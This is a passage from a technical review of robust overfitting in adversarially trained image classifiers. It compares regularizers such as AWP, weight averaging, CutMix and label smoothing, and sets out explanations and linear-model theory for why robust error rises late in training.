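Wu and colleagues plotted the robust loss of a ResNet-18 as they moved its weights in random directions. The loss surface stayed flat until about epoch 100, when robust test accuracy peaked, then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. They saw the same pattern with other networks, data sets and learning-rate schedules.

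Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with a measurement:

sharpness = average over v of robust loss(w + v) − robust loss(w)

They average over ten random perturbations v, each up to half as long as the weights of the layer it changes, and compute new attacks on the images for each one. A lower value means a flatter region. The size of v has to be relative to the size of the weights because normalization makes the weights' size almost irrelevant to the network's predictions. A common alternative measure, the largest curvature of the loss, fell from 1,990 to 505 when Stutz and colleagues scaled a network's weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, although the network's robustness stayed the same.

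Across their CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness measured with random weight perturbations had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. When sharpness was measured with the most harmful small perturbation instead, the correlation was only 0.54. This fits poorly with the design of AWP, which Wu and colleagues based on the worst-case perturbation.

The next table shows sharpness on the random measure and robust error under AutoAttack, in percent, for some of the ResNet-18 networks. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find flat regions.

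| Method added to PGD training | Sharpness | Robust error, final | Robust error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9 | 48.9 |

AWP produced a much flatter and more robust network than PGD training alone, but flatness does not determine robustness. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table, yet its final robust error was almost 10 points higher than that of the network trained with extra images. Weight averaging lowered robust error without making the network flatter.

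The correlation may also partly reflect the network's confidence. Late in training, the robust test loss reached about 4, above the 2.3 of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. A loss this high means the network is confidently wrong about many attacked images. Label smoothing makes the network less confident, which lowers the loss and the sharpness, but most of those images remain misclassified. In the table, label smoothing nearly halves the sharpness but reduces the final error by only 1.6 points.

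Early stopping removes most of the differences between methods. AWP lowers the error at the end of training by 8.5 points, but the error with early stopping by only 1.0. Stutz and colleagues measured these errors on 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which makes the ranking of the early-stopped networks uncertain.

### Weight averaging and self-distillation

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the average for testing. One common version updates the average w′ after every step:

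w′ ← τw′ + (1 − τ)w

With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last 1,000 or so steps. Training continues with the unaveraged weights w, so the method adds very little overhead.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested weight averaging separately with several kinds of adversarial training. The experiments used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs. HAT and ARoW are variants of adversarial training, and MART is another, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. The table shows the change from adding weight averaging, in percentage points:

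| Training method | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| TRADES | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| ARoW | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| HAT | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| MART | −6.3 | −2.0 |

The PGD and ARoW rows match the claim about as closely as any result for a regularizer. In both rows, averaging raises robust accuracy by more than 2 points, and the change in standard accuracy is smaller than its standard error. MART is a clear exception, because averaging lowers both accuracies.

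*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match both the labels and the output probabilities of a teacher network with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues used two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained on ordinary images. The student minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, one for the labels and one for each teacher. Like label smoothing, this replaces hard labels with softer ones, but the teachers' probabilities differ from image to image.

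Across five data sets and several kinds of attack and training, Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in standard accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. The smallest gain in standard accuracy is larger than the largest gain in robust accuracy, which is the reverse of the claim that regularization improves robustness while barely changing standard accuracy.

Weight averaging alone did not change the standard accuracy of the PGD-trained wide ResNet, so distillation probably accounts for most of the increase. The teacher trained on ordinary images is an obvious source, since such networks have much higher standard accuracy than adversarially trained ones. Longer training may also help, because a method that prevents robust overfitting lets training continue while standard accuracy is still rising. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial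 Training* (2023) notes that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best standard accuracy.

*Soften to Defend* (2024) reports an example of this. With Chen and colleagues' method, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 84.7% standard accuracy at its best checkpoint and 85.4% at the end of training, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 49.3% to 49.4%. Pang and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18, which used neither distillation nor weight averaging, had 82.5% standard and 48.5% robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but it also suggests a larger gain in standard accuracy than in robust accuracy.

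*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested which parts of the combined method are needed to prevent robust overfitting. With well-chosen settings, an adversarially trained teacher was enough without weight averaging or the ordinary teacher. The full combination reduced the gap between the best and last checkpoints to almost zero on CIFAR-10, but not reliably when the weight-averaging settings changed.

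### CutMix, and why augmentation alone had disappointed

CutMix replaces a rectangle in one training image with a patch from another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. It works well in ordinary training, but stronger augmentation had repeatedly failed to improve adversarial training. Rice and colleagues, for example, found that neither cutout nor mixup beat early stopping.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that CutMix needs weight averaging. They trained a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 using TRADES and early stopping. They tested it with AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and a third attack aimed at specific wrong classes. Robust accuracies are in percent:

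| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Random crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.5 |

The paper's comparison of single and combined networks implies that CutMix reaches 52.5% without weight averaging, which is slightly worse than random crops. With weight averaging, it does 3.1 points better.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating weight averaging as a way to combine several networks with little extra computation. Adversarially trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions of successive snapshots. Averaging helps most when the snapshots are equally accurate but make different mistakes. CutMix seems to meet both conditions. It keeps robust accuracy steady after the learning rate drops, and out of 10,000 attacked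 test images, each of three snapshots misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right.

With random crops, robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse, and a long average includes too many of them. The best τ was 0.9925, which averages over slightly more than one pass through the training data. With CutMix, longer averages kept improving robustness, including at τ = 0.999, which averages over about ten passes.

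The network without augmentation doesn't fit this explanation well. It should show the most robust overfitting, yet it gained 7.5 points from weight averaging, more than either of the other networks.

Mixup gained less than CutMix, although weight averaging helped it too. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, averaging added up to 5.79 points to mixup's robust accuracy, but mixup still ended only 0.9 points above random crops. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending whole images destroys fine detail that robust networks need, while CutMix preserves that detail within each patch.

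The effect of CutMix on standard accuracy depends on the network. The next table gives the change from replacing random crops with CutMix, in percentage points, with weight averaging in both cases:

| Network and data | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −2.6 | +1.8 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | −1.3 | +2.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Wide ResNet, 267 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
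| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters, CIFAR-100 | +3.9 | +1.8 |
| Wide ResNet, 267 million parameters, CIFAR-100 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters, SVHN | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters, Tiny-ImageNet | +0.4 | +2.0 |

With CutMix, the two smaller networks lose standard accuracy and all the wide ones gain it. A likely reason is that CutMix makes training harder, so a small network that already struggles to fit attacked images underfits. If so, CutMix improves standard accuracy when the network is large enough, which is the opposite of what the claim would lead us to expect. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, standard accuracy even improves more than robust accuracy.

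### The same regularizers in ordinary training

All these comparisons follow reading (a), which applies both tests to the same adversarially trained network. Reading (b) also requires measuring each regularizer's effect on a network trained on ordinary images. Wu and colleagues tested AWP only with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues also tested label smoothing only with adversarial training, but they cite earlier findings that it cannot replace adversarial training. Networks trained on ordinary images with label smoothing still fail against longer attacks and attacks designed to defeat this defence.

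In a rough comparison, simple augmentation raises robust accuracy by about three times as many percentage points as standard accuracy. Random crops raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 53.7%, or by 11.4 points, in Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained network without weight averaging. Hernández-García and König trained a wide ResNet of about the same size on ordinary images, using weight decay and dropout. Flipping and shifting the images raised its standard accuracy by 3.6 points. However, augmentation cut standard error by a larger fraction, about two fifths, compared with a fifth for robust error.

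Weight averaging also helps ordinary networks. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of training techniques and architectures, reports a notable improvement for many of them. Rebuffi and colleagues call the results of cutout, CutMix and mixup in ordinary training "extremely compelling". It is therefore doubtful that these methods have a negligible effect in ordinary training.

Adversarial training leaves regularizers more room to improve test accuracy than ordinary training does. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and reached robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. They put the gap in ordinary training below 10 points. A regularizer that closed a quarter of each gap without lowering training accuracy would add about 10 points of robust accuracy, but less than 2.5 points of standard accuracy in an ordinarily trained network.

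### Methods sorted by their effect on standard accuracy

The table below groups the main results by whether standard accuracy rose, fell or stayed within half a percentage point of its earlier value. Several methods appear in more than one group, so the network, the data and the form of adversarial training matter as well as the regularizer. Robust accuracy rises in every row except the last, but standard accuracy changes more than robust accuracy does in five of the eleven rows. All changes are in percentage points. The CutMix rows compare CutMix with random crops, both with weight averaging.

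| Standard accuracy | Method | Network and data | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Self-distillation with weight averaging | Several | +3.7 to +6.7 | +0.2 to +2.0 |
| Rose | CutMix | Largest wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Rose | CutMix | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Rose | AWP | ResNet-18, SVHN | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| Rose | AWP with TRADES | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +3.1 |
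| Held | Weight averaging | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Held | Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Held | AWP | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Fell | CutMix | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −2.6 | +1.8 |
| Fell | AWP | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −3.6 | +2.6 |
| Fell | Weight averaging with MART | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | −6.3 | −2.0 |

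## What does a network learn while its robust error rises?

During robust overfitting, a network must be learning something about the attacked training images that doesn't carry over to attacked test images. In most of Rice and colleagues' runs, standard test error fell slightly over the same period. A good explanation has to cover both what the network learns and why it raises test error only under attack.

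Researchers have attributed the rise in robust error to labels that the attack makes wrong, hard training images, easy training images, the drop in learning rate, and the loss of features that several classes share. These explanations overlap, and many experiments fit more than one. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

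Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* argues that this label may no longer fully fit the perturbed image. An attack on a photograph of a cat might add enough of a dog's features that an ideal classifier would give "cat" a probability of 90% instead of 100%. Training that still uses 100% then has the same effect as mislabeling a tenth of a large group of such images. The attack alters every image in the training set, so even slight shifts in these probabilities add up to a lot of label noise.

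The paper proves a lower bound on the share of wrong labels for the case where an ideal classifier guides the attack. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows, the bound is

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σ₁/L) − (ε²/4)σ₂

q is the average probability that the ideal classifier gives to the labels of the original images. L limits how fast the classifier's probabilities change with the input, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the lower and upper limits on their curvature. When the perturbation limit ε is small, the first term dominates, so the bound grows with ε and is higher when the original images are ambiguous. Robust overfitting follows the same pattern and disappears when ε is small or the training images are especially clear.

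In the most telling experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 training images once, then trained a new network on this fixed set with ordinary rather than adversarial training. With perturbations of 16/255, the new network overfitted badly. Networks trained on the original images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, did not. Perturbing the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the direction of the perturbation matters.

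Noisy labels can also produce double descent over the course of ordinary training. Double descent also appeared in adversarial training when the researchers ran it long enough. The robust test error of a wide ResNet rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs.

If wrong labels are the problem, better labels should help. The researchers blended each original label with the output of an adversarially trained teacher, and chose the blend that best predicted held-out labels. Training on the blended labels instead of the originals raised accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training from 41.4% to 48.8%. Standard accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.5%.

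The weak point of this explanation is that nobody can observe the true label probabilities of a perturbed image, so the paper approximates them with an adversarially trained network. A person would normally still see a cat in a cat image after a change of 8/255, and the definition of robust error requires the label to stay the same.

Label noise also raises standard error in ordinary training, so it doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) may provide part of the answer. It reports that as the share of deliberately wrong labels grew, error under attack jumped sharply while standard error grew much more slowly. A plausible reason is that a network can fit a wrong label by changing its prediction only in a small region around the mislabeled image. Few natural test images fall into such a region, but an attacker can push an image into one. This could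 explain why standard error rises less than robust error, but not why standard error falls.

### Memorizing hard images

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also treats the labels as noisy, but attributes the noise to particular images. Some images naturally lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a network should not be confident about them under attack. Ordinary (one-hot) labels still train the network toward full confidence, which it eventually reaches by memorizing the images.

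Large networks have the capacity to memorize attacked training images. When Dong and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones, a wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on these images. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did not significantly reduce this ability. PGD training failed to converge on random labels, which they attribute to unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity.

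They also trained two networks independently and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. Hardness is therefore mostly a property of the images. The correlation doesn't show that fitting the hard images raises robust error, but later experiments tested that more directly.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked images by their average loss over training. They then trained separate networks on the easiest, random and hardest images, using 10,000 of each. With PGD training, robust test error rose late in training on the random images but not on the easiest ones, and training on the hardest ones failed almost completely. On the full data set, the network fitted the easy images first. Later, the loss on the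 harder images fell fastest, and robust test error rose at the same time.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* and report the figures in percent. In most of their experiments, they measured robust accuracy with A³, an efficient alternative to AutoAttack.

| Training images | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | PGD training, standard accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy |
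|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The hardest images are almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training, but adversarial training on them produces a network with robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

A second experiment shows that the network memorizes these images. The adversarially trained network could classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly when they were in the training set, but 0% when Lee and colleagues left them out. It classified many of the easiest images correctly even without training on them.

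Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. Hard images therefore seem to contain information that helps the network classify natural images but makes it more vulnerable to attack.

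Lee and colleagues also prove that this pattern occurs in a simple model. Adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on every kind of test example, while standard accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones. But the model assumes that hard examples have no features that survive an attack, so much of the result follows from that assumption.

### Why memorization can help standard accuracy

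Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately on CIFAR-100. They gave each training image a memorization score, which is the probability that a network classifies the image correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. About 40% of the training images scored above 0.15, and they called these images atypical. They then found the test images whose classification depended on atypical training images.

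During adversarial training, standard accuracy on these atypical test images gradually rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy on them stayed near 10% throughout, even though the network learned to classify most of the attacked atypical training images. Memorizing atypical training images helps the network classify similar test images, but only when those images aren't attacked.

Adversarial training on atypical images also lowered the network's accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without any atypical images had 92% standard and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all the atypical images included, these fell to 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. Atypical images did not cause this drop in ordinary training.

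Together, these results can explain the asymmetry. Suppose a quarter of the test images are atypical. A loss of 7 points on the other three quarters lowers overall standard accuracy by 5.25 points, but a gain of 21 points on the atypical quarter cancels it. Robust accuracy has no such gain, so a loss of 8 points on the typical images lowers it by 6 points overall. This is an illustration, because the loss on typical images comes from comparing different training sets rather than stages of one training run. Still, only this account includes a measured reason for standard accuracy to hold steady or improve.

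A second reason may be that the network becomes more sensitive to small changes in its input. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound on this sensitivity for each network. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the bound was 39 times higher after training on the hardest images than after training on the easiest, and at 2/255 it was 12 times higher. A highly sensitive network can still classify unaltered images correctly. The bounds are loose, though, so the true sensitivities could differ by much less.

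Hard images are not simply harmful. Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images improved robustness as long as they stopped training early. Lee and colleagues found that removing images helped only up to about the hardest 20%. They therefore kept all the images and smoothed each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. The table compares this with ordinary label smoothing, which used the same average amount but spread it evenly:

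| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.19 | 51.80 | 92.96 | 35.20 |
| Even smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 92.65 | 38.44 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 | 92.94 | 42.01 |

The result supports the hard-image explanation, because the same amount of smoothing helps more when it is applied mainly to hard images. It also closely matches the original claim, since robust accuracy rises by 2.2 and 6.8 points while standard accuracy changes by less than 0.1.

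### Fitting easy images too closely

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They noticed that under a weak attack, where robust overfitting does not occur, most training images have a small loss. Under a strong attack, some have a small loss and others a large one. They removed each group in turn to find out which one causes the overfitting.

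Yu and colleagues prevented overfitting by removing images with a small loss, starting at the beginning of training. Removing images with a large loss shortly before overfitting normally starts did not prevent it. They conclude that some images become too easy as the network grows more robust, and that fitting these images further causes the overfitting.

A further experiment suggests that the two explanations may overlap. Among images with a small loss, those that reached it only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 caused most of the overfitting. Liu and colleagues found that the loss on hard images falls fastest in the same period, so many of the "easy" images that cause overfitting may be hard images that the network has just memorized. Neither study followed individual images closely enough to confirm this.

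The removal experiment also does not show that easy images are the cause. Dropping every image whose loss falls below a threshold prevents the network from fitting any image very closely, whether it was easy or hard to begin with. The experiment therefore shows only that very close fitting is harmful.

If hard images cause robust overfitting, removing images with a large loss should prevent it, but it didn't when Yu and colleagues tried it. Dong and colleagues had more success with Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects images with small losses for the other to train on. This shrank the gap between the best and final accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.1. The results may differ because Co-teaching repeats its selection throughout training, whereas Yu and colleagues removed images only once.

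Yu and colleagues also tried raising the loss of any image whose loss fell below 1.5. One version perturbs the network's weights, as AWP does, but only to increase the loss on those images. With a ResNet-18, it raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.1% to 50.3%. Another version scales the loss of those images back up to 1.5. A network trained this way finished with 56.9% accuracy under PGD and almost no overfitting, but only 26.9% under AutoAttack. So a method can remove robust overfitting and still leave a network less robust than plain PGD training does.

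The easy-image explanation doesn't account for why only robust error rises, and Yu and colleagues' main results cover only robust accuracy. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), adding a loss on unperturbed images to the weight-perturbation method raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. It also increased the share of training images with a small loss. This suggests that fitting the training images more closely can improve accuracy on natural images while reducing it under attack.

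### The drop in learning rate

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who changes the images, and a trainer, who changes the weights. At a high learning rate, the two stay in balance and robust accuracy levels off. A lower rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments and fit patterns it could not fit before. In their experiments, robust test accuracy did not decline over a full run at a constant rate, but declined whenever they lowered the rate. Larger cuts to the rate caused more severe overfitting.

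They argue that the newly fitted patterns are non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on natural images but that an attacker can easily alter. To test this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Without a drop in learning rate, the network still got fewer than 25% of them right after epoch 150, but after a drop it got most of them right.

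Fitting these images can teach the network a false association. Suppose an attacker adds a faint dog-like pattern to a picture of a cat. When the network learns to label the result "cat", it learns to treat the dog-like pattern as evidence of a cat. At test time, an attacker can then make the network label a picture of a dog "cat" by strengthening a pattern that dogs already have.

Only this account predicts that if the network often mistook attacked training images of cats for dogs before the drop, it will more often mistake attacked test images of dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across pairs of classes, and the correlation grew steadily after the drop. Without a drop, there was almost no correlation.

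However, robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues saw it on SVHN before the learning rate had changed, and the 1,000-epoch double-descent experiment in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* used a fixed rate throughout. A drop can also help at first. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, robust test error fell just after the drop, then began to rise. The lower rate lets the network learn useful patterns as well as misleading ones.

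Wang and colleagues object that label noise and double descent also occur in ordinary training, so they can't explain why only adversarial training overfits. This objection doesn't quite apply to the label-noise explanation, in which the attack itself creates the noise. Wang and colleagues explain the difference in a similar way, since they attribute overfitting to misleading patterns added by the attacker, and ordinary training has no attacker.

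It explains less well why standard error doesn't rise in the adversarially trained network. Natural pictures of dogs also contain the dog-like patterns that the network now associates with cats, so standard accuracy should fall at least a little. In Wang and colleagues' own baseline, standard accuracy rose from 81.6% at the best checkpoint to 84.7% at the end. The false associations may be too weak to change the answer on most natural images, but something else must then explain the improvement.

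The proposed remedy, ReBAT, limits how closely the network can fit the training images after the learning rate drops. It makes the drop smaller, averages the weights, and penalizes the network when its predictions differ from those of the averaged network. A ResNet-18 trained with ReBAT finished with 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.3% for plain PGD training, but its standard accuracy was lower, at 81.9% compared with 84.7%. With CutMix added, longer training no longer reduced robustness, and final robust accuracy rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500.

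### Features that classes share

Some features, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, belong to more than one class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* argues that networks learn such features early in adversarial training and later abandon them. A wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as "car", so it stops the network from becoming fully confident that a picture shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have, even though wheels still help to distinguish a car from a cat or a bird.

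The researchers measured how much each feature contributes to the score of each class on attacked test images. They then computed the cosine similarity between every two classes and added up the positive values. The total ranges from 0 to 90 for ten classes, and a higher total means the classes share more features.

| Training limit | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, final | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
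|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At a limit of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the similarity hardly changed between the best and final checkpoints. It also hardly changed when the network learned from a teacher's softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, such as "truck" for a picture of a car.

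These are correlations, and they don't hold throughout training. At epoch 10, the network trained at 8/255 had a similarity of 16.7 and a robust accuracy of 36.9%. By the end, its similarity was lower but its robust accuracy was higher. Sharing fewer features could also be a side effect of fitting one-hot labels very closely rather than the reason robustness declines.

The explanation does suggest why standard accuracy might escape. The paper includes a simplified three-class model in which each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other two classes. All the features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the network gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to the shared ones, the chance that the correct class beats a given rival under attack is

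Φ( (w₁ + w₂)(μ − 2ε) / ( σ√(w₁² + w₂²) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let μ = 3σ and ε = σ. With equal weights, the correct class wins 92.1% of the time under attack and almost always without one. If the network drops the shared features, so that w₂ = 0, it wins only 84.1% of the time under attack but still 99.9% without one. An attack leaves the network with little margin for error, so losing a useful feature costs it much more. As with label noise, this can explain a negligible rise in standard error, but not a fall.

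### Which experiments separate the explanations?

A method's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The table shows how four methods changed a ResNet-18's accuracy at the end of training, in percentage points, compared with plain PGD training in the same study. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues proposed, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes new predictions that differ from it.

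| Method | Explanation behind it | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels blended with a teacher's output | Wrong labels | −0.4 | +7.4 |
| Temporal ensembling | Memorized hard images | −2.0 | +7.8 |
| Co-teaching | Memorized hard images | −2.6 | +6.7 |
| ReBAT | Learning-rate drop | −2.8 | +8.9 |

All four make it harder for the network to fit its training labels with full confidence, and they improve robust accuracy by similar amounts. Combining methods doesn't necessarily help. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* reports that adding temporal ensembling to Yu and colleagues' weight perturbation did not improve robust accuracy further. The two methods are based on opposing theories about hard and easy images, but they probably prevent much the same kind of fitting.

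Varying the strength of the attack doesn't show which explanation is right. All of them are compatible with little or no overfitting when the attack's limit is small. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reports that overfitting peaks at a limit of about 10/255 and becomes milder beyond it. This can still be consistent with label noise. A stronger attack should distort the labels more, but noise does harm only if the network fits it, and very strongly attacked images are hard to fit.

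Training on a fixed set of perturbed images is more informative. The network still overfits even though the perturbations no longer adapt to it, so an imbalance between attacker and trainer can't be a necessary cause of overfitting. The other half of Wang and colleagues' explanation is still possible, because the fixed images contain patterns from other classes but keep their original labels.

The most direct evidence on the asymmetry comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels before adversarial training. Standard accuracy fell but robust accuracy stayed about the same, so the correct labels of these images had helped the network classify natural images but had made it no more robust than random labels did. When the researchers randomized the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, both accuracies fell.

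## Why can regularization lower robust risk and not standard risk in linear models?

Linear models are simple enough that researchers can often calculate both risks exactly. A linear model that fits its training data exactly usually has some weight unrelated to the true pattern. Like the extra weights of classifier B in the five-feature example, this useless weight matters mainly under attack. A penalty that removes it can therefore lower robust risk even when standard risk stays the same or rises slightly. The useless weight can come from noise in the training labels or from having too few examples.

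### Mislabelled examples within the attacker's reach

*How benign is benign overfitting?* proves that, under certain conditions, any classifier, linear or not, that fits wrong labels is vulnerable to adversarial attack.

Suppose inputs fall into 100 small clusters of equal probability, each cluster belongs to one class, and a random 1% of the training labels are wrong. By the theorem's formula, about 92,000 training examples are enough to put at least one mislabelled example in every cluster with 99% probability. A classifier that fits every training label is wrong at each of these mislabelled examples. Every test input lies within one cluster's width of such an example, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can make the classifier wrong on all of them, which gives a robust error of 100%. The standard error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled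 points.

A second theorem in the paper compares two families of classifiers, one more restricted than the other. The inputs lie close to whole numbers on a line, and the true label depends only on the nearest whole number. Classifiers in the restricted family must give the same label to all inputs near a given number, so they can't fit a wrong label among correct ones. The best-fitting classifier in this family has zero standard and robust error. Classifiers in the second family can cut the line into intervals of any size. Some of them fit every training label and still have zero standard error, but all those that fit every label have a robust error of at least 10%. The restriction changes only the robust error, as claimed, though the researchers constructed this distribution for the proof.

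Both results require enough data that mislabelled examples lie close to typical test inputs. With images, the number of small clusters could be enormous. The paper also acknowledges that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them.

### Noise makes the weights longer

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with noisy target values under the conditions for benign overfitting, with a few strong features and a great many weak ones. They prove that as the number of training examples grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero, but its robust risk grows without limit for any fixed ℓ2 limit ε > 0 on the attack.

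Their proof rests on the length of the weight vector w. An attacker who moves an input by ε in the direction of w changes the output by ε‖w‖, which leads to

ε²‖w‖² + standard risk ≤ robust risk ≤ 2( ε²‖w‖² + standard risk )

with ‖w‖² averaged over the noise. A model can therefore have a tiny standard risk and a large robust risk if its weights are long but lie mostly on features that hardly vary.

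Suppose the earlier example, with 10,000 weak features of variance 0.01 each, has 100 training examples with noise of variance 1. By a rough calculation, the weights that the interpolator needs to fit this noise have a squared length of about 1. On a new natural input, those weights add only about 0.01 to the squared error, because the features vary so little. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can add at least 0.25.

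Would a ridge penalty solve the problem? Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, every penalty λ > 0 satisfies

standard risk(λ) / ( ‖w\*‖² × standard risk(0) ) + robust risk(λ) / ε² → ∞

where w\* is the vector of true weights and λ = 0 gives the interpolator. At least one of the two terms must grow without limit. A strong penalty may keep the robust risk bounded, but then the standard risk ends up many times higher than the interpolator's. It can still tend to zero, only more slowly. In this setting, then, regularization improves robustness at the expense of standard risk.

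The result holds only when the feature variances and the true weights both decline slowly from the strongest feature to the weakest, and the noise is neither too small nor too large. If either declines quickly, a model that uses only the strongest features can achieve both low standard risk and low robust risk. If the true weights are very small, a stronger penalty lowers robust risk without slowing the fall in standard risk.

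Hao and Zhang also extend their result about the interpolator, but not the one about penalties, to wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

### Could a different interpolator be robust?

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) ask whether any interpolator, not just the minimum-norm one, can be robust when the data are noisy. They assume only that the true function is smooth and that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube.

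Without an attack, some interpolators lower their risk as fast as any method can when data accumulate. With an attack of radius r, interpolation adds an unavoidable term to the risk:

average over x of E max over i within r of x of ( |ξᵢ| − δ )₊²

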